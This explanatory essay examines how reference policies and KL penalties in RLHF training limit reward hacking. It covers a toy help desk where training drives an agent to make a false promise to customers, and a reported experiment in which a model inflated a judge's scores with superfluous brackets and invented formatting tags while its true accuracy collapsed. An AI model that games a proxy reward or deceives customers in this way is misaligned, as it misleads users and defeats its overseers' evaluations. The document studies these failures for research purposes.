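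With many prompts, Blahut–Arimoto and resets lead to different policies. Blahut–Arimoto converges to a policy that still incurs a penalty for responses that depend on the prompt. With resets, the penalty in each round is the divergence from the previous round's policy, which shrinks to zero as the policy settles. In the limit, resets therefore penalize neither drift in average behaviour nor dependence on the prompt, so the policy maximizes the proxy on every prompt that b allows it to.

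The table shows how often customers receive the false promise at β = 2 in three versions of the help desk. The last two columns give the results after unlimited rounds.

| What the false promise earns | Fixed reference (staff) | Blahut–Arimoto | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 from every customer | 2.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 from every customer | 1.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.2, but only from the 1% who use a certain phrase | 2.6% of them | 0% | 100% of them |

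When the promise earns 0.75, resets do better than the other two methods, because the proxy ranks the right department higher and the policy eventually follows the proxy exactly. When the promise earns reward only in a rare situation, resets do worst, because they lack both the averaging step that makes Blahut–Arimoto drop such an exploit and a lasting reference to the staff's behavior.

In the first version, Blahut–Arimoto reaches the harmful policy sooner than resets do. After five rounds the promise is at 56%, compared with 13% for resets. Averaging dilutes what the policy has learned about departments, because each department is right for only half the customers, but it doesn't weaken the promise, which is rewarded with every customer.

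Ortega's unfinished draft, *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, stops where the two procedures begin to differ. Its algorithm is for a model that writes text without a prompt, so it could equally be called a series of resets. The draft then turns to responses that depend on a prompt. It notes that the reward does not shape the distribution prompts come from, so the same training would bias the model. The draft ends with an objective whose mutual-information term is blank.

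Ortega could continue in two natural ways. He could pool the accepted responses from all prompts and train a reference on them without the prompts, which would be Blahut–Arimoto. Or he could fine-tune the model on each response together with its prompt, as developers normally do, which would be a reset and would leave no mutual-information penalty.

The draft's acceptance test lets the help-desk agent drift far from the staff. Since exact rounds add up, Ortega could also replace the test with a fixed number of rounds.

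### Summaries scored by a gold reward model

The derivation suggests that resets should be no safer than a weaker penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and their results were often better than the derivation predicts.

The task was to summarize Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It chose the better summary from each pair, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model on about 278,000 of these choices. The language models then learned from the smaller model's scores, which were the proxy reward. The gold model's scores served as the true reward. The researchers could therefore measure both rewards throughout training, which is rarely possible with human raters.

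They trained four language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. One version of the training kept the reference fixed, and the other reset it, normally every 200 steps. They tuned the penalty weight separately for each version. For the smaller Pythia model, they tried weights of 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets, so the penalty between resets was several times stronger.

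The table shows how often the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to the reference summary. The last two columns are for direct preference optimization (DPO) and TR-DPO, a version that resets its reference policy.

| Model | Before training on rewards | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
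| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points in three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 1.5B, lost half a point, which is best treated as a tie because Ackermann and colleagues give only one figure per setting. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model did better than the larger Pythia model did with a fixed reference.

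TR-DPO made little difference in any of the models. It was designed for a different purpose, to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred responses along with that of rejected ones. GRPO does not have that problem, so fixing it cannot explain why resets helped there. An earlier method, Elastic Reset, periodically replaces the policy with an average of its recent versions and restarts that average from the original model. Unlike an ordinary reset, this keeps bringing the original model back into training.

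### Equal proxy reward, higher true reward

Ackermann and colleagues used Pythia 1B to test whether resets work only by weakening the penalty, in which case a weaker penalty to the original model should work just as well. They first tried a range of constant weights, and none matched the gold scores that resets achieved. They then kept the original reference but divided the weight by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third, and so on, which would give the same policy as resets if every stage were solved exactly. This schedule did better than a constant weight but still fell short of resets.

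They also compared a fixed reference at a weight of 0.06 with resets at a weight of 0.3, which in theory should match after five rounds. By step 1,200 the two had similar proxy rewards, but the model trained with resets had a clearly higher gold score. So the derivation is a good guide to how far the proxy rises, but it can't predict true reward when training doesn't solve each round exactly, because two policies with the same proxy score can differ in how much of that score comes from errors.

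Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the optimum that training finds. At a sharp optimum, a small change to the model's parameters causes a large drop in proxy reward. At a flat one, the reward barely changes. Their argument has three steps:

1. Long training within a round tends to reduce the size of the gradient, which favours flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, small changes to a response also tend to leave its proxy reward nearly unchanged.
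3. If the true reward never changes abruptly between similar responses, an abrupt change in the proxy must be an error. Flat optima avoid errors of this kind.

The third step has a precise form. Take two responses within distance δ of each other, and suppose that the true reward can differ by at most Lδ between them while the proxy differs by more than K, a larger number. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. A judge following the true reward then prefers either response with probability at most σ(Lδ), but the proxy predicts a preference of at least σ(K) for one of them. From this gap they prove that

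the proxy's excess prediction loss ≥ 2 [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × the share of such pairs

For example, if K = 3 and Lδ = 1, the two probabilities are 95% and 73%. If a tenth of all pairs are of this kind, the proxy's average prediction loss is at least 0.01 nats above the minimum.

Measurements during training fit this account. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model's predictions on the model's own summaries became more accurate, so the next round began with a better proxy. Longer rounds also gave better results, although 400 steps per round took too much compute to use routinely.

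The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it does not apply directly to text. It also does not cover a proxy that is wrong over a wide region. If a reward model overrates a false promise however the agent words it, the promise is a flat optimum, and training that favours flat optima would not steer the agent away from it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments.

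### General instructions and a judge that models can fool

The advantage mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Here the language model GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final responses. At 0.5 billion parameters, models trained with resets beat the reference responses in 17.4% of comparisons, against 16.9% for those trained with a fixed reference policy. Resets gave slightly worse results in larger models, with win rates of 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion.

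For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole process with two more starting models and reward models. Resets did worse in one of these comparisons, 22.3% to 25.1%, and better in the other, 42.4% to 38.5%, which used the most accurate of the three reward models. The sample is small, but this pattern is the opposite of what one would want from a safeguard against a bad proxy. The runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps, so with one reset every 200 steps, the original reference's influence had little time to fade.

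Ackermann and colleagues also tested gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients and uses no KL penalty. It did better than resetting the reference or keeping it fixed at all three model sizes, with a win rate of 59.2% for the largest. This supports their view that flatness matters, and it shows that a method can limit reward hacking without a reference policy.

Their clearest case of reward hacking used school mathematics problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The judge was another model of the same size, which saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table compares this judge with a program that checks answers by fixed rules. The figures are the percentage of test problems the model answered correctly after training. Before training, it answered 37.5% correctly.

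| Training method | Reward from the model judge | Reward from fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty to a fixed reference | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, models trained on the judge's scores learned to raise them with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, while true accuracy collapsed. The penalty to a fixed reference prevented most of this. With rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit, the same penalty made almost no difference to this model, though it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

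Training without a penalty failed so badly that this would have been a good test of resets, but Ackermann and colleagues did not include them. Their results don't show whether a model whose reference keeps moving would stay near 55% or gradually decline toward 2%.

### How gradient ascent can lose the best response

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain the benefit of resets in terms of learning speed. They measure a starting model by its coverage, the average number of responses one must draw to get an optimal one. They prove that ordinary gradient ascent can make optimal responses almost vanish, even when the starting model has good coverage and so already produces them fairly often.

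Their example has one prompt. The best response earns 1 and starts with probability 1/6. A second response earns slightly less, 1 − 3ε, and starts with probability 1/3. Many worthless responses share the remaining half. Each response has its own parameter, and gradient ascent without a penalty changes that parameter in proportion to

π(a) × [r(a) − average reward]

When ε is 0.01, the second response earns a reward of 0.97 and the average reward starts at 0.49. The expression is 0.085 for the best response and 0.16 for the second. The second response therefore gains probability almost twice as fast, because the model produces it twice as often. Its lead then makes it gain faster still. As it takes over, the best response becomes less likely, which weakens the gradient that could restore it. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer would see steady progress followed by a long plateau.

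Huang and colleagues prove that reaching and staying within ε of the highest reward takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε. When ε is 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in 10 billion during those steps. Best-of-N sampling from the starting model would have found that response with 95% probability in 17 draws.

A KL penalty to the starting model does not prevent this. At the exact solution, the odds of the second response against the best one are 2 exp(−3εβ). To be within ε of the highest reward, the policy must choose the best response at least twice as often as the second, which requires a β of at least ln 4/(3ε). That is 46 for ε = 0.01 and about 4,600 for ε = 0.0001. A penalty this weak noticeably affects the policy only after the best response has become extremely rare. The exact fixed-reference solution would still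 favour the best response, but gradient ascent takes too long to reach it.

Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, with β around 1. The policy then stays close enough to its reference that the best response remains common enough to learn from, and the small gains accumulate over the rounds. Suppose each round ends close enough to its exact solution, and let C be the starting model's coverage, 6 in this example. After T rounds, the policy falls short of the highest reward by at most

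log(2C) / (βT)

With β = 1, 249 rounds are enough to come within 0.01. Huang and colleagues also prove that on most prompts, every policy along the way gives the optimal responses at least half their original probability.

They illustrate the difference with a modified example in which the second response earns 0.8 and the best one starts with a probability of 1 in 16. With a fixed reference and β = 23.6, training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. With β = 0.78 and a reset every 100 steps, it took 2,911. Twenty-nine rounds at 0.78 add up to a total β of about 23, so the faster run ended about as far from the starting model as the slower one.

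With a reset every 10 steps, training reached the same reward in only 520 steps. Ackermann and colleagues found that longer rounds were better, but they measured true reward while training on a flawed proxy. So the round length that makes training fastest may not be the one that best avoids the proxy's errors.

The full guarantees for gradient-based training cover only simplified models that adjust weights on fixed features, use a reward that is linear in those features, and treat a whole response as a single action. The example of collapse requires only one prompt and exact gradients, so collapse is a real weakness of gradient ascent, though how often it occurs in language models is an open question.

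### An optimal response is optimal only for the given reward

All of these theorems assume that the reward is correct, and they define an optimal response as one with the highest reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the theorems still guarantee that resets will efficiently find the response with the highest proxy reward, regardless of how it affects the people who receive it.

At the help desk, the proxy scores the false promise highest. For a customer with a billing question, the staff choose the right department 49.5% of the time and make the promise 1% of the time. By the formula above, the parameter for the right department at first grows about 35 times as fast as the one for the promise. Ordinary gradient ascent therefore begins by making the promise rarer relative to the right answer, and this failure to find the proxy's optimum protects customers for a while. With resets and exactly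 solved rounds at β = 2, the promise gains on the right department from the first round, and its odds relative to the right department grow by half in every round after that.

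## What developers report about the reference in released models

Developers who write about the reference in their technical reports mostly discuss how it affects the speed and stability of training, and seldom present it as a safeguard against harm.

### The supervised model as reference

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences set the early pattern. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the penalized objective to optimal control theory and names them among those who brought it to language models. Since 2019, the reference in RLHF has usually been the supervised model, which has learned to imitate example responses but has not yet been trained on rewards.

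Ouyang and colleagues used this kind of training in 2022 to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite that work as an example of keeping a policy near a reference to limit over-optimization. They illustrate over-optimization with a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting model, while the scores from a stronger reward model peaked and then fell.

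This reason for the penalty is that the reward model is most reliable on responses like the supervised model's. A developer can accept this reason without believing that the supervised model rarely does harm, which the cost bound for a trusted base requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives a second reason, that training without the penalty may make a model forget what it could do before.

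### Dropping the penalty when rules check the answers

The argument about reward models is much weaker when a program checks answers against known solutions, because the program is about as accurate far from the reference as near it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, among those who stopped using the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. It attributes the trend to the penalty's tendency to slow training, sometimes without improving the result. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also removes the penalty, according to *BFS-PO* (2026).

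The successor to GLM-4.5 continued this practice. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the developers removed the KL term from training on reasoning problems "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards were right-or-wrong verdicts on mathematics, science, coding and tool use, but some came from judge models, which are easier to fool than fixed rules, as Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment showed.

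Dropping the reference also saves memory and computing time. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, count four language models in a standard pipeline for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO: the policy, the reward model, a critic that predicts future reward, and the frozen reference. GRPO has no critic, and rule-based checks replace the reward model, so the reference is the only model left besides the policy. It needs much less memory and computation than a critic because it never trains. The GLM-5 developers mention faster improvement, not this saving, as their reason for removing the KL term.

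GLM-5 and DAPO still compare the policy with a recent version of itself through a rule called clipping. In GLM-5, training stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.28 times its value under the recent version. The recent version keeps changing, so these increases can compound. Nineteen increases of 28% multiply a probability by more than 100. Clipping therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move from the initial policy.

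### A moving reference at DeepSeek and Moonshot

The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the KL penalty for its reasoning model R1 but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers say they wanted to balance room for exploration against stable training. They also suggest that the penalty in PPO may keep responses short, because PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token and a long response accumulates more of it. With a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, a 100-token answer is penalized for 0.1 nats and a 10,000-token answer for 10. GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward.

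The KL penalty weight for R1 was 0.001, ten times the weight in NVIDIA's experiments with resets but still far too small to give a useful density-ratio bound, even between resets. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the division multiplies the rewards by about two or more and weakens the penalty further relative to them.

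The supervised model seems to have done little to constrain the result of the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning. This stage lasted 1,700 steps and used scores from reward models only in the last 400. The developers say they kept most settings from the first stage. If those included the reset schedule, the supervised model stopped being the reference at step 400, and by the time the reward models were added at step 1,300, the reference was a copy of the policy from step 1,200. The developers limited the number of steps because they had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

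Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built the reference into the training loss. Huang and colleagues, in their theory of resets, show that the Kimi methods have the same effect as a KL penalty with a reference that moves. Rearranging the exponential formula gives

(1/β) log [π(a|s) / reference(a|s)] = r(s,a) − (1/β) log Z(s)

The Kimi methods train the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. One version replaces the last term with the average reward, which is a good approximation when β is small. For example, if half the responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the exact term at β = 0.1 is 0.512 and the average is 0.5. The reference in each round is a recent policy, so the method needs neither a separate penalty nor an explicit reset. A developer can therefore regularize toward a reference without listing a KL penalty among the settings.

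### A penalty that varies by subject

DeepSeek still used a KL penalty at the end of 2025, but its developers no longer recommended the same strength for every subject. They write in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. This is consistent with the view that the penalty is least useful where a program can check the answer.

They also corrected their estimate of the divergence. Let x be a token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current policy. The old estimate for a sampled token was x − log x − 1, and its gradient raises the token's log-probability with a weight of x − 1. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.005, x is 100 and the weight is 99, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

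The corrected estimate multiplies the old one by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the response. Differentiating the product gives a weight of log x times this ratio, which is about 4.6 in this example if the two policies nearly agree. The developers said they made the change for stable convergence. The correction makes the penalty work as its formula requires, but staying close to the reference is no safer than before.

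### Copying specialist models

In 2026, both GLM and DeepSeek turned to distillation, in which a model learns to imitate one or more teacher models. The GLM-5 developers found that training for one goal after another eroded skills from earlier stages. Their final stage therefore uses the finished models from those stages as teachers. For each token that the model writes, the training signal is

log [teacher's probability / model's probability]

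This signal's average over the model's own responses is the negative of the model's KL divergence from the teacher. Training therefore minimizes the same kind of divergence that the RLHF penalty measures, but without an opposing reward term.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models, each first trained in its own field with supervised learning and GRPO. The final model is trained to minimize a weighted sum of its divergences from the specialists. The developers say this avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixing the training or averaging the models' parameters. They compute each divergence over the whole vocabulary because estimates from single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

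A teacher model is a fixed reference, but reward optimization has already shaped it. If a teacher trained for help-desk work has learned to make the false promise to every customer, a student that copies it exactly will do the same, and its divergence from the teacher will be zero.

When several teachers apply to the same prompt, a cautious one can suppress a harmful response that another gives more often. With weights that sum to 1, the best policy for such a sum is proportional to the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose two teachers have equal weight, and one makes the false promise 10% of the time and the other 0.1%. The final model makes it about 1% of the time, compared with 5% for a plain average. But the DeepSeek developers intend the model to learn from the specialist relevant to each task, so a cautious teacher would give little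 protection on prompts in another specialist's field.

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek also replaced separate reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses against written rubrics and is trained by reinforcement learning to judge them better. The developers report that this gives robust scores with little human annotation. If the policy drifts, its judgments may drift too, so a reference outside this training loop would be more valuable than before.

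### Gaps in the evidence

Most of this evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls R1 the clearest documented recipe for training a reasoning model. Closed developers publish much less. Besta and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it increased reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude for its reasoning model o3, but we can't tell from this whether training used a reference, or which one.

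Knowing which algorithm developers used is not enough to identify the reference. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares open replications of R1 by starting model, amount of data, algorithm and reward. Many used GRPO, which can have a fixed reference, a moving one or none. Huang and colleagues find little agreement among leading open recipes even on which objective to optimize.

The reports also give little evidence about how much the penalty or the choice of reference affects scores, because the developers changed several things at once. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers corrected the KL estimate, but they also excluded some outdated responses from training and made two other changes to keep training consistent with the conditions under which the model wrote its responses. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty in a system that also had a new correction for differences between the software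 that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them.

Smaller experiments can isolate the effect of the penalty. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it made GRPO collapse on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, with errors increasing during training. The models were trained from scratch, with no supervised model to stay near, so the reference was the recent policy that had produced the training data. A reference can therefore stabilize training even when there is no reason to trust its behavior.

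### Whether anyone trusts the reference for safety

None of these developers says they kept, weakened or moved the reference because it rarely does harm. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read. The R1 developers therefore collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning in a conversational style, trained a model on them, and started reinforcement learning from that model. They call the motivation primarily product-driven. The GLM-5 developers use responses by human experts as anchors to make the model's writing more natural and raise its quality.

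The R1 developers trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. They rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and higher with an external risk-control system. A fixed reference that already refused dangerous requests could have helped preserve those refusals, but R1's KL penalty was weak and its reference was regularly reset, so training depended on the safety reward to preserve them.

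These reports do not describe a mutual-information penalty with an optimized reference either. The supervised models, recent policies and specialist teachers all take the prompt as input, unlike the reference in a mutual-information penalty.
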